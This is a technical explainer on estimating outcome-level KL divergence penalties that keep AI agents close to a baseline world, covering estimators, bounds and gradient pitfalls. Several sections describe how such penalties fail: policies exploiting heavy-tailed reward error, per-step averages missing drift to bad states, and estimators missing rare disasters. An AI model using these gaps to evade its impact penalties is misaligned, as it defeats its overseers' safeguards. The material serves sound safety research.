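# Estimating the KL divergence between an agent's outcomes and a reference world from samples

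## What an outcome-level KL penalty measures

A divergence penalty on outcomes is a term in an AI agent's training objective. It penalizes the agent for making the world's likely states differ from those that a trusted baseline, such as a cautious policy or no action at all, would have led to. Designers can rarely write a reward that captures everything they care about, and an agent that strongly optimizes a flawed reward can drive the world into states nobody thought to forbid. To use a divergence penalty, designers don't have to list forbidden states, but they do need a baseline and a measure of distance from it, usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. A world of realistic size has far too many possible outcomes to enumerate, so designers have to estimate the divergence from simulated or observed samples.

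*Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (2017) proposed that the world with the AI running should not differ too much from a baseline world in which the AI is never successfully turned on. *Low impact agency* (2023), a review of such proposals, describes a version that compares the distribution of chosen features of the world after an action with their distribution after doing nothing. Chatbot training already uses a similar penalty. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports that most 2026 implementations of that method, which trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers, subtract a KL term from the reward. But that term compares the text two models would write, so it measures a difference in their actions. The forum post *How load bearing is KL divergence from a known good base* argues that the penalty should instead limit the change in the distribution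 over outcomes.

### Two distributions and a price

An outcome $x$ can be a final state of the world, a whole history, or a summary of one, such as whether a dam is still standing. The agent distribution $P$ gives the probability of each outcome when the agent acts. The reference distribution $Q$ gives its probability under the baseline. Nobody has $Q$ itself, and what enters the computation is a reference model, a learned or hand-built approximation of it. Training then tries to maximise

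$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}[R(x)] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\lambda$ sets the price of divergence. The KL divergence is the average, over the outcomes the agent produces, of the logarithm of the density ratio $P(x)/Q(x)$:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if $P$ assigns positive probability to any outcome that has zero probability under $Q$.

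*RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) interprets KL divergence in terms of evidence. Suppose an observer sees what happened and wants to know whether the agent or the baseline caused it. When the agent did, KL(P‖Q) is the average evidence the observer gets for the right answer. If the divergence is near zero, the agent's presence is hard to detect from the outcome.

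The objective also has a known optimum. Lambert derives it for language models, and the same algebra holds for outcomes if the agent could bring about any distribution it liked:

$$P^*(x)\;\propto\; Q(x)\,e^{R(x)/\lambda}.$$

The optimal distribution weights each outcome's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. An outcome with $Q(x)=0$ therefore keeps probability zero regardless of its reward. If there are only two outcomes and the reference odds against one are a million to one, that outcome reaches probability 0.9 when its reward exceeds the other's by about $16\lambda$.

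### Why the direction matters

If a world has two outcomes, one ordinary and one new, and an agent brings about the new one with probability 0.9, the KL divergence depends only on how likely the new outcome is under the reference.

| Reference probability of the new outcome | KL(P‖Q), nats | KL(Q‖P), nats |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 5.9 | 2.3 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 12.1 | 2.3 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 18.3 | 2.3 |
| 0 | infinite | 2.3 |

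KL(P‖Q) rises by about 6.2 nats (0.9 times the logarithm of 1,000) each time the new outcome becomes a thousand times less likely under the reference, with no upper limit. KL(Q‖P) hardly changes, because it averages over what the reference produces, which almost never includes the new outcome. It reflects only the agent's reduction of the ordinary outcome to a tenth of its former probability. A penalty on KL(Q‖P) would therefore be 2.3 nats whether the reference produces the new outcome once in a thousand runs or never. KL(Q‖P) becomes large when the agent stops doing things the reference often does, so it is useful for imitation but poor at detecting novelty. Machine-learning papers often call KL(P‖Q), the direction used in the penalty, the "reverse" KL.

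Cohen and colleagues defend this direction on safety grounds, because a bad outcome that is impossible under the baseline stays impossible under any policy with finite divergence from it. Total variation distance doesn't guarantee this, since it measures how much probability has moved but not where it went. An agent allowed a total variation distance of 0.01 can put one per cent of its probability on any outcome, even one that is impossible under the baseline.

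KL(P‖Q) also has a weakness. Because it is an average under the agent's distribution, it adds only a small penalty for a small chance of disaster, even when the agent has made that disaster far more likely. If an agent causes a disaster with probability 0.01, where the reference gives it 10⁻⁶, the disaster is 10,000 times likelier but the divergence is only 0.08 nats. (The chi-squared divergence, which averages the ratio instead of its logarithm, is about 100 for the same pair.) In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study rewards whose error is heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are rare but more common than under an exponential distribution. They show that some policies can then collect arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while achieving no more real utility than the base model. The reward models whose tails they measured looked light-tailed, and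 they prove that in that case loosening the penalty does increase real utility. They worry that future rewards from messier sources could be heavy-tailed.

### What a limit on KL buys

Suppose the designer keeps KL(P‖Q) below some limit. How likely can the agent make an arbitrary event $A$, such as a flood or a deleted database?

Throw away everything about the outcome except whether $A$ happened. By the data-processing inequality, transforming the data can only make two distributions harder to tell apart. So the divergence between two coins, one landing heads with probability $P(A)$ and the other with probability $Q(A)$, is at most KL(P‖Q). Written out, the coin divergence is

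$$P(A)\ln\frac{1}{Q(A)}+(1-P(A))\ln\frac{1}{1-Q(A)}-h,$$

where $h$ is the entropy of the agent's coin. The middle term is never negative and $h$ is at most $\ln 2$, which leaves

$$P(A)\,\ln\frac{1}{Q(A)}\;\le\;\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)+\ln 2 .$$

*Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) uses this argument as the core of its proof of a much wider family of bounds.

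With a limit of 10 nats, $P(A)$ is at most about 0.77 if $Q(A)$ is 10⁻⁶, and at most 0.39 if $Q(A)$ is 10⁻¹². These bounds are nearly tight, since solving the coin divergence exactly gives 0.76 and 0.39. For events that the reference puts above roughly 1 in 44,000, the bound exceeds one and so guarantees nothing. For a 10-nat limit to hold an event to one per cent, the reference must give it a probability of about 10⁻⁴³⁷, which is too small for any simulation to confirm. Tightening the limit helps much more. At 0.1 nats, one per cent requires a $Q(A)$ of only about 2 × 10⁻⁷. This last figure comes from solving the coin divergence directly, because the bound's $\ln 2$ term is much larger than the 0.1-nat limit.

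Either way, the guarantee depends on $Q(A)$, and in practice on the reference model's estimate of it. If a catastrophe's true baseline probability is 10⁻¹² but the reference model puts it at 10⁻⁶, the maximum probability of catastrophe that a 10-nat limit allows the agent doubles. For events absent from the model's data, the estimate depends more on how the model was built than on anything observed.

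A penalty can indirectly limit the divergence. If the reward lies between 0 and $B$, and the agent could have copied the baseline, then at the optimum the divergence is at most $B/\lambda$, since otherwise copying would have scored better. In practice, though, Cohen and colleagues had trouble with a fixed penalty per token (a word or word fragment) when fine-tuning a language model. Either the agent found a strategy whose reward far outweighed the penalty, or the penalty was so strong that the agent never learned anything. They then designed a network that cannot exceed a given KL limit instead.

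### From outcomes to actions

Outcome probabilities are usually unavailable, but a policy's action probabilities are often already in memory. The two are related when the baseline is also a policy acting in the same environment as the agent.

Write $\pi$ for the agent's policy, $\pi_0$ for the reference policy, and $T$ for the environment's transition probabilities. A history $\tau$ is a sequence of states and actions $s_1,a_1,s_2,\dots,a_H,s_{H+1}$, and its density ratio is

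$$\frac{P(\tau)}{Q(\tau)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)\,T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}=\prod_{t=1}^{H}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)} .$$

The environment's terms cancel. Taking logarithms and averaging over the agent's histories gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_\tau\,\|\,Q_\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}\ln\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_0(a_t\mid s_t)}\Big].$$

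Shani, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) prove this as a lemma in *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* and use it to train models on whole conversations. The environment there includes the human user, and it drops out of the sum even though nobody can model the user's replies exactly.

An outcome is a function of the history, so by the data-processing inequality, the outcome KL is again at most this sum of action log-ratios. The gap between the two is the divergence between the ways the two policies reach the same outcome. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the gap exactly for a policy that generates its actions through a chain of intermediate random variables. If one keeps only the executed actions, the gap splits into one non-negative term for the states and another for the intermediate variables.

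The gap between the summed action KL and the outcome KL can be as large as the sum itself. For example, suppose an agent chooses at each of 100 steps between two keys that do exactly the same thing. If the reference presses them equally often and the agent presses one of them nine times in ten, the action KL sums to 37 nats but the outcome KL is zero. An action-level penalty is a safe substitute in the sense that it never understates the outcome KL, but it may mostly penalize differences in behavior that don't affect the outcome.

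### Where the link breaks

The transition probabilities cancel only if the same $T$ appears in the numerator and denominator. If $Q$ comes from a separately learned world model, with transition probabilities $\hat T$, each step keeps an extra term $\ln\big(T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)/\hat T(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\big)$. *A Variational Perturbative Approach to Planning in Graph-based Markov Decision Processes* (2019) gives this general form for two processes that differ in both policy and dynamics. If an agent copied the reference policy perfectly, its action terms would sum to zero, but a model error of 0.01 nats per step would still produce a divergence of 10 nats from the model's predictions after 1,000 steps. Running both policies inside the learned model restores the cancellation, but the result then measures divergence in the model's world instead of the real one.

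Using a learned copy of the reference policy also causes trouble, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality. Cohen and colleagues give a counterexample with two actions, one of which the trusted policy never takes. Learning cannot establish this with certainty, so the imitation takes that action with a tiny probability, and the agent matches the imitation exactly. The divergences of the agent and the trusted policy from the imitation can both be made arbitrarily small, yet the agent's divergence from the trusted policy is infinite.

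If the baseline is a world where the AI was never turned on, as in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, there may be no reference policy. The dynamics also differ, because people behave differently when an AI is running. One could model absence as a policy that always does nothing, but then the first real action has reference probability zero and the action sum is infinite. That sum is still an upper bound, but a useless one, since the outcome KL might be tiny. In this case, one has to estimate the divergence between outcomes directly. $Q$ also needs a careful definition. The 2017 paper conditions an ordinary probability distribution on the AI not having been turned on, which requires that this could have happened, and suggests in a footnote that a counterfactual supposition might suit better where causal effects are the concern.

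Finally, the bound applies to the total divergence over all steps. Suppose the reference policy takes a dangerous shortcut once in a million steps and the agent takes it once in a thousand. The divergence at each step is about 0.006 nats, which looks negligible. Over 1,000 steps it adds up to 5.9 nats, and the chance that the shortcut happens at least once rises from 0.1 per cent under the reference policy to 63 per cent under the agent. Cohen and colleagues therefore urge practitioners to consider total KL rather than KL per token. Discounting can also understate the total, because later deviations count for less. *Behavior Priors for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives a per-step penalty whose terms shrink by a factor $\gamma$ with each step. At $\gamma=0.99$, a deviation at step 500 counts for less than a hundredth of one at the start.

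Discounted problems have their own summary of what a policy brings about, the occupancy measure. It is the discounted share of time that a policy $\pi$ spends in each state, or in each state-action pair:

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s,\,a_t=a\}\Big].$$

One can think of an occupancy measure as a snapshot of the history at a random moment, so the data-processing inequality also bounds the KL between two occupancy measures by the discounted sum of action divergences. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, prove that the two are equal for text that a model writes token by token, where each state records every action that led to it, in order. They also prove that the discounted *average* of action divergences, which is the sum multiplied by $1-\gamma$, can fail as a safeguard. In their construction, the base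 policy has a small chance at each step of moving from a good state to a bad one it can never leave, and a second policy doubles that chance. With a long enough horizon, the averaged penalty is negligible, but the bad state's share of the time spent in the two states rises from a half to about two thirds. The result also holds for chi-squared and a family of other divergences, under any increasing scaling fixed in advance. Similarly, in their glucose-control simulation, a policy that gives only slightly less insulin at each step ends with glucose levels far outside the healthy range.

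Occupancy penalties respond to this kind of drift, and in trained agents they have often done better than action-level penalties. But occupancy measures the share of time spent in each state. At $\gamma=0.99$, a state that every run visits exactly once has a share of at most one per cent, so a brief event with permanent consequences shows up only if the state description continues to record that it happened.

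### What the designer can get at

How to estimate any of these quantities depends mostly on which probabilities the designer can compute. Sometimes the designer can compute both $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ for a given outcome $x$. Language models are the standard case. As Lambert describes, one samples text from the model in training, scores it under both that model and the reference model, and averages the difference of the log-probabilities. The action sum can also be estimated this way, since it needs only the two policies' action probabilities, not the environment's.

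Often we have only samples from the agent and the reference world, such as logs or simulator runs, and no formula for the probability of an outcome under either. This is the case for occupancy divergences, which Laidlaw and colleagues estimate by training a network to tell the agent's state-action pairs from the baseline's.

The remaining possibility is a reference simulator that the designer can query. The designer can try to estimate $Q(A)$ directly by starting the simulator from chosen states, or by steering it towards one particular disaster and counting how often the baseline reaches it.

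## Averaging log-ratios when both probabilities can be computed

If the designer can compute both $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$, the averaging that Lambert describes for language models works for any kind of outcome. Over $n$ runs of the agent, the estimate is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)},\qquad x_i\sim P.$$

The average of the log-ratios is the plain Monte Carlo estimator. The expected value of each term is the KL divergence, so the average is unbiased, meaning that its expected value is also the KL divergence for any number of samples $n$. Its variance is the variance of a single log-ratio divided by $n$, so making the standard error ten times smaller takes a hundred times as many samples.

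The true divergence is never negative, but a single log-ratio is negative whenever the outcome is more likely under the reference. In the earlier example, a disaster has probability 0.01 under the agent and 10⁻⁶ under the reference, so the divergence is 0.08 nats. No disaster happens in 37 per cent of batches of 100 runs, and the estimate is then −0.01, because the ordinary outcome is slightly less likely under the agent than under the reference. A batch with two disasters gives an estimate of 0.17. The errors average out over many batches, but a negative estimate in a single batch turns the penalty into a small bonus.

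Smaller divergences take more samples to estimate to the same relative accuracy. When $P$ and $Q$ are close, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the divergence, so estimating a divergence of 0.005 nats to within 10% takes about 40,000 samples.

### Schulman's three estimators

Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compares this estimator with two alternatives that are never negative. Write $r=Q(x)/P(x)$, the density ratio upside down, for an outcome $x$ sampled from the agent. Then

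$$k_1=-\ln r,\qquad k_2=\tfrac12(\ln r)^2,\qquad k_3=r-1-\ln r .$$

The first estimator is the plain log-ratio. The second is biased, but its expected value agrees with the KL divergence to second order when $P$ and $Q$ are close. The third is unbiased and adds a control variate to the log-ratio, which is a quantity with a known mean of zero that is negatively correlated with the log-ratio's error.

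The only obvious control variate is $r-1$. Its mean under the agent is zero because $\sum_x P(x)\,Q(x)/P(x)=\sum_x Q(x)=1$, as long as the agent gives some probability to everything the reference does. So $-\ln r+\alpha(r-1)$ is unbiased for any fixed $\alpha$. Schulman sets $\alpha=1$ so that the resulting estimator, $k_3$, is never negative, since $\ln r\le r-1$.

The value of $\alpha$ that minimizes the variance is a different matter. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, show that the covariance between the log-ratio $\ln(P/Q)$ and $r$ is minus the sum of the two KL divergences. The best coefficient is therefore

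$$\alpha^*=\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q)+\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)}{\mathrm{Var}_P(r)} .$$

The denominator is the chi-squared divergence with $P$ and $Q$ swapped. For nearby distributions, each KL is about half the denominator, so $\alpha^*$ is close to 1 and $k_3$ is nearly optimal. As the distributions separate, the denominator grows much faster than the numerator, so $\alpha^*$ falls. Once $\alpha^*$ drops below a half, $k_3$ is noisier than $k_1$.

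Schulman tested the estimators on two normal distributions with equal variance, using ten million samples. The first two rows below are his results, and the third comes from the exact formulas for the same distributions with their means further apart. All entries except the true KL are given as multiples of the true KL, and each spread is the standard deviation of an estimate from one sample.

| True KL, nats | $k_1$ spread | $k_2$ bias | $k_2$ spread | $k_3$ spread |
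|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 20 | 0.002 | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 1.73 | 1.7 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 3.5 |

Schulman concluded that $k_3$ looked strictly better than $k_2$. At 0.005 nats, $k_3$ needs about 200 samples to reach the precision that $k_1$ reaches with 40,000. For these curves, however, $k_3$ needs more samples than $k_1$ for the same precision once the divergence passes about 0.63 nats, and an agent that pursues a reward hard will often exceed that.

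### The missing half nat

A low spread among the samples can also be misleading. Suppose the reference gives outcome $A$ probability 0.5 and the agent gives it 10⁻⁶. The true KL is about 0.693 nats. A batch of 1,000 samples misses $A$ with probability 0.999, and then every sample is the other outcome, with $r=0.5$. In that case $k_1$ is correct at 0.693, but $k_3$ is $0.5-1+0.693=0.193$. The spread within the batch is zero despite this error, because every sample gives the same value.

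Still, $k_3$ is unbiased. The missing half nat comes from one sample in a million, for which $r$ is 500,000 and $k_3$ is nearly as large. If that sample turns up in a batch of 1,000, the average of $k_3$ jumps to about 500 nats. The same sample would move the average of $k_1$ only from 0.693 to 0.679, because $k_1$ depends on the logarithm of $r$.

$k_3$ can underestimate the divergence in this way by at most the reference probability of the outcomes the agent has abandoned, so never by more than one nat. An error of that size hardly matters if the limit on the divergence is 10 nats, but it matters a lot if the limit is tight. If an agent has practically stopped producing outcomes that make up 9.5 per cent of the reference's probability, the true divergence is 0.1 nats, but the $k_3$ estimate will normally be 0.005. If the agent gives those outcomes a probability of exactly zero, taking more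 samples will never recover the missing 0.095 nats.

Both estimators miss disasters that the agent causes too rarely to appear in the batch.

### Exact divergence at each step

When an outcome is a sequence of choices, one can do better than either. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token before it picks one, yet $k_1$ uses only the probability of the token it picked. Amini and colleagues use all of them. At each step of a sampled sequence they compute the exact KL divergence between the two next-token distributions, add these up along the sequence, and average over the $n$ samples:

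$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}_{\mathrm{RB}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t}\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_{i,t})\,\big\|\,\pi_0(\cdot\mid s_{i,t})\big).$$

Here $s_{i,t}$ is everything that precedes step $t$ in sample $i$, so only these prefixes remain random. This is an example of Rao-Blackwellization, which replaces part of a random estimate with its exact conditional average. The resulting estimate is unbiased and never negative, and it requires computation of the same order as generating the text. In the one-step example above, it gives 0.693 on every draw. The method also works for any other agent with a manageable list of actions.

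Amini and colleagues used a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews as the reference and trained a copy of it to write positive reviews. They cut 512 prompts of two to eight tokens from held-out reviews and generated 4,000 continuations for each. Re, Ghosh and colleagues, who include two of the three original authors, repeated the experiment with their own trained copy in *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026). The table gives the mean estimate and the standard deviation with one sample per prompt, in nats.

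| Estimator | Amini and colleagues | Re and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.69 ± 3.32 |
| $k_3$ | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.47 ± 35.67 |
| $k_3$ with fitted $\alpha$ | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.36 ± 11.44 |
| Rao-Blackwellized | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.69 ± 2.05 |
| Rao-Blackwellized, fitted coefficient | – | 6.69 ± 1.90 |

The spreads in the first column are much smaller, presumably because Amini and colleagues aggregate over the prompts first. Both experiments rank the main estimators the same way. Rao-Blackwellization cuts the standard deviation by about a third, roughly the same reduction as doubling the number of samples. $k_3$ is more than ten times noisier than $k_1$.

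The low means for $k_3$ are surprising because the estimator is unbiased. Amini and colleagues attribute them to numerical instability in computing $Q/P$. But the shortfalls of 0.48 and 0.22 nats are also about what we would expect if the 4,000 samples per prompt had missed the negative reviews that the trained model now rarely writes. Amini and colleagues attribute the high variance to those same reviews.

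Lower variance also helped in training. Amini and colleagues trained five models with each estimator of the penalty's gradient, and the runs that used the Rao-Blackwellized estimator varied much less in reward and divergence. They then trained 18 more models with each estimator, at different penalty strengths. Of the models that no other model beat on both reward and divergence, 76 per cent were trained with the Rao-Blackwellized estimator.

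Amini and colleagues also offered a proof that their estimator never has higher variance than $k_1$, but Re and colleagues disprove the claim with a counterexample that uses two-token strings. The agent writes "ax" or "bx" with probability ½ each, while the reference writes "ax" with probability ¼, "bx" with ¼ and "bz" with ½. Both of the agent's strings have a log-ratio of exactly ln 2, so $k_1$ has zero variance. The step-by-step estimate still has the correct mean, but it is 0.14 nats after an "a" and 1.24 after a "b". After a "b", the first log-ratio is low and the second is high, and they offset each other in $k_1$. The step-by-step estimate replaces the first log-ratio with its average over both tokens, which no longer offsets the second.

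In practice such cases are uncommon. Across eight pairings of model and reference, Re and colleagues found that the step-by-step estimator had lower variance than $k_1$ on 98.5 per cent of 4,096 prompts. For one pairing, based on the Tülu 3 model, it had higher variance on 12.3 per cent. The gains were largest when agent and reference were close. Between successive training rounds of a Gemma 2 model, its variance was 6 to 11 per cent of that of $k_1$. Mixing the two estimators with a fitted coefficient fixed most of the cases where the step-by-step estimator did worse.

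### Which estimator to train on

To reduce the KL divergence, a training algorithm needs its gradient with respect to the agent's parameters. Many programs compute this gradient by automatically differentiating an estimate of the KL. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that the result is usually wrong, even when the estimate is unbiased. The parameters affect the divergence by changing both each outcome's log-ratio and how often each outcome occurs, but differentiating the estimate on a fixed batch captures only the first effect.

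Differentiating $k_1$ gives a gradient of zero on average, so using it as a penalty only adds noise. Differentiating $k_2$ gives the correct gradient on average, even though $k_2$ is itself biased, because the derivative of $\frac12(\ln r)^2$ is the log-ratio times the gradient of $\ln P$. Differentiating $k_3$ gives, on average, the gradient of KL(Q‖P) instead of KL(P‖Q). GRPO, a popular algorithm for training models to reason, uses $k_3$ in this way.

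For a safety penalty this reversal is serious, because KL(Q‖P) hardly responds to novelty. Tang and Munos give the policy that such training converges to for a single choice:

$$P_{\mathrm{rev}}(x)=\frac{\lambda\,Q(x)}{c-R(x)},$$

where the constant $c$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Return to the world with one ordinary and one new outcome. Under the intended penalty, an outcome with a reference probability of 10⁻⁶ needs about $16\lambda$ of extra reward to reach probability 0.9, and one with 10⁻¹² needs about $30\lambda$. Under the reversed penalty, both need about $10\lambda$. The penalty has stopped charging more for outcomes that the reference considers less likely.

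Many programs also compute a separate loss for each token of a sequence, and Tang and Munos point out that this ignores how an early token affects the divergence at later ones. If an agent takes a step that leads to unfamiliar situations, the loss doesn't penalize that step for the divergence that follows.

The alternative is to subtract the estimate from the reward without differentiating it. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) compared both placements for $k_1$ and $k_3$ by training Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on mathematics problems. Only $k_1$ in the reward has an unbiased gradient for whole sequences.

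| | In the reward | In the loss |
|---|---|---|
| $k_1$ | stable, best results | often unstable |
| $k_3$ | partial or complete collapse | stable, weaker results |

With the weakest penalty, Qwen trained with $k_1$ in the reward scored a relative 6 per cent higher on mathematics and 19 per cent higher on science questions outside its training than Qwen trained with $k_3$ in the loss. For Llama the gains were 16 and 4 per cent. These exam scores show which setup trains well, but they don't measure how near each setup keeps an agent to its reference.

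$k_3$ probably collapses in the reward because, for a single choice, the extra term $r$ makes training minimise KL(P‖Q) *minus* KL(Q‖P). In the example with outcome $A$, the agent has nearly stopped producing $A$, and the penalty should push it back towards $A$. Instead, the agent receives a penalty of 500,000 nats on the rare occasion that $A$ occurs, so training makes $A$ even rarer.

Other recent work mostly agrees. In *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies models that refine a whole passage at once instead of writing it token by token, only $k_2$ trained stably. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) combines the value of $k_3$ with the gradient of $k_2$. When summing over the whole vocabulary takes too much computation, *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) computes the terms for the most likely tokens exactly and samples one token from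 the rest. This has the same expected value as sampling alone and a lower variance. *KL for a KL* (2026) subtracts the KL as a baseline to make the gradient less noisy, and reports that an approximation with a 30 per cent error keeps about 91 per cent of the benefit.

All of this assumes fresh samples from the current agent. Large training runs often reuse samples from a slightly older version. In that case, none of the four configurations that Shah and colleagues tested is unbiased, though the two that were stable with fresh samples remained stable. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, $k_3$ on samples from any other source is still non-negative but no longer estimates either KL divergence. Weighting each sample by how much more likely the current agent is to produce it than the source it came from corrects for this, but the weights become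 very noisy over long sequences.

An outcome penalty fits naturally in the reward, because the log-ratio of an outcome is available only once the episode has ended, and designers usually can't differentiate through the world.

### Many histories, one outcome

The probability of a language model's output is a single product of token probabilities, because the output records every step that produced it. An agent's outcome can usually be reached through many different histories. For example, the probability that a dam is still standing is the sum of the probabilities of the astronomically many histories that leave it standing.

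Call the density ratio of a history $w(\tau)=P(\tau)/Q(\tau)$, which is easy to compute when agent and reference share an environment. Summing over the histories that lead to $x$ gives

$$\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}=\sum_{\tau\to x}\frac{Q(\tau)}{Q(x)}\,w(\tau)=\mathbb{E}_{Q}\big[w(\tau)\mid x\big].$$

The ratio for an outcome is the average of the history ratios, taken over the ways the reference would have reached that outcome. The logarithm is applied to this average, so one has to estimate the average separately for every outcome, and each estimate has its own variance. Rao-Blackwellization doesn't help, because it gives a more precise estimate of the divergence between histories rather than between outcomes.

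In the earlier example of 100 choices between two equivalent keys, the agent presses the keys in a ratio of nine to one and the reference presses them equally often. The true outcome ratio is 1, so its logarithm is 0. But each press multiplies $w$ by 1.8 or 0.2, and a typical reference history has a $w$ of around 10⁻²². The average of $w$ over reference histories is 1 only because of extremely rare histories with enormous ratios. With a million reference histories, the sample average would typically be a few millionths, giving an estimated log-ratio of about −13 nats.

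The agent's histories can also be used to estimate the divergence, since $Q(x)/P(x)$ is the average of $1/w$ over those that reach $x$. This estimate errs in the opposite direction and is too high on average. With one history per outcome, its average is the history divergence, which is 37 nats in this example. More histories bring it down, but a million still leave it at about +13. The true value lies between the averages of the two estimates, which are still 26 nats apart after two million histories. The number of histories needed can grow exponentially with the divergence between the agent's and the reference world's histories.

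This case is easy because every history reaches the outcome $x$. Usually we must first find reference histories that end in $x$, which is hard for the outcomes that matter most for safety, because the reference almost never reaches them.

Language models have a mild version of the problem, since several token sequences can spell the same text. When Re and colleagues estimate how often a phrase occurs, they compute the probability of its standard token sequence exactly and estimate the others by sampling. This works because the standard sequence has most of the probability. A single history rarely accounts for most of the probability of an outcome in the world, which is a good reason to learn the ratio from the outcomes alone, with a classifier.

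## Learning the density ratio with a classifier

A designer can learn the log-ratio from outcomes alone by running the agent and the reference world many times each, then training a classifier to tell the two sets of outcomes apart. If the classifier's inputs are only a summary of the world, the result is the divergence between summaries.

Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's score for outcome $x$, positive when the agent looks like the likelier source. The usual training objective is the logistic loss:

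$$L(f)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim P}\ln\!\big(1+e^{-f(x)}\big)+\mathbb{E}_{x\sim Q}\ln\!\big(1+e^{f(x)}\big).$$

Raising the scores of agent outcomes lowers the loss, and so does lowering the scores of reference outcomes. A single outcome $x$ contributes $P(x)\ln(1+e^{-f})+Q(x)\ln(1+e^{f})$. Setting the derivative with respect to $f$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{P(x)}{1+e^{f}}+\frac{Q(x)\,e^{f}}{1+e^{f}}=0\quad\Longrightarrow\quad f^*(x)=\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)} .$$

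So the ideal classifier's score is the log-ratio, provided $Q$ is positive wherever $P$ is. Rhodes, Xu and Gutmann (2020), in *Telescoping Density-Ratio Estimation*, note that the logistic loss needs no separate normalization, whereas some other losses recover the ratio only up to an unknown factor. If the training set contains $n_P$ agent outcomes and $n_Q$ reference outcomes, the log-ratio is the score minus $\ln(n_P/n_Q)$.

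The KL estimate is the average score over $n$ fresh agent outcomes:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{KL}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}f(x_i),\qquad x_i\sim P.$$

The agent outcomes used to average $f$ should be ones the classifier did not train on, because a classifier tends to be overconfident about its training data. Averaging $-f$ over reference outcomes would instead estimate KL(Q‖P), which hardly changes when the agent produces novel outcomes.

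### Fitting the ratio directly

Other methods skip the classifier and fit the ratio itself. Liu (2026), in *Density Ratio Estimation with Stein Displacement Fields*, sets out a standard one, the KL importance estimation procedure or KLIEP. It models the ratio as a weighted sum of non-negative functions, $r(x)=\sum_k\alpha_k\phi_k(x)$, and solves

$$\max_{\alpha\ge 0}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln r(x_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1m\sum_{j=1}^{m}r(y_j)=1,$$

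where the $x_i$ are agent outcomes and the $y_j$ are reference outcomes. The constraint is there because the true ratio averages to one under the reference. The maximum is itself an estimate of the KL divergence.

If the ratio has the form $e^{f}$ divided by the average of $e^{f}$ over the reference outcomes, it satisfies the constraint automatically. KLIEP then becomes a sample version of the Donsker-Varadhan formula:

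$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sup_f\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\ln\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f}\big]\Big\}.$$

Any function $f$ gives a lower bound, because the KL divergence minus the expression in braces is $\mathrm{KL}(P\|Q_f)$, which is never negative. Here $Q_f(x)=Q(x)e^{f(x)}/\mathbb{E}_Q[e^f]$ is the reference with the same exponential weighting that gave the optimal agent earlier. The difference is zero when $f$ equals the log-ratio plus any constant.

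Xu, Wei and Ma (2025), in *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio*, list the related formula of Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sup_f\Big\{\mathbb{E}_P[f]-\mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f-1}\big]\Big\}.$$

The best $f$ is now one plus the log-ratio, with no free constant. For the same $f$, this bound is never higher than Donsker-Varadhan's, because $\ln z\le z/e$. But it contains only plain averages, so gradients from small batches are unbiased.

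Neither formula is guaranteed to give a lower bound once sample averages replace the exact ones. Suppose the outcome is a reservoir's water level, measured in standard deviations from its usual value. Reference levels follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and agent levels follow one with mean 10, both with standard deviation 1. The true log-ratio is $10x-50$ and the true divergence is 50 nats. With 100,000 reference runs and the ideal $f(x)=10x$, the Donsker-Varadhan estimate is typically about 67 nats, well above the true divergence.

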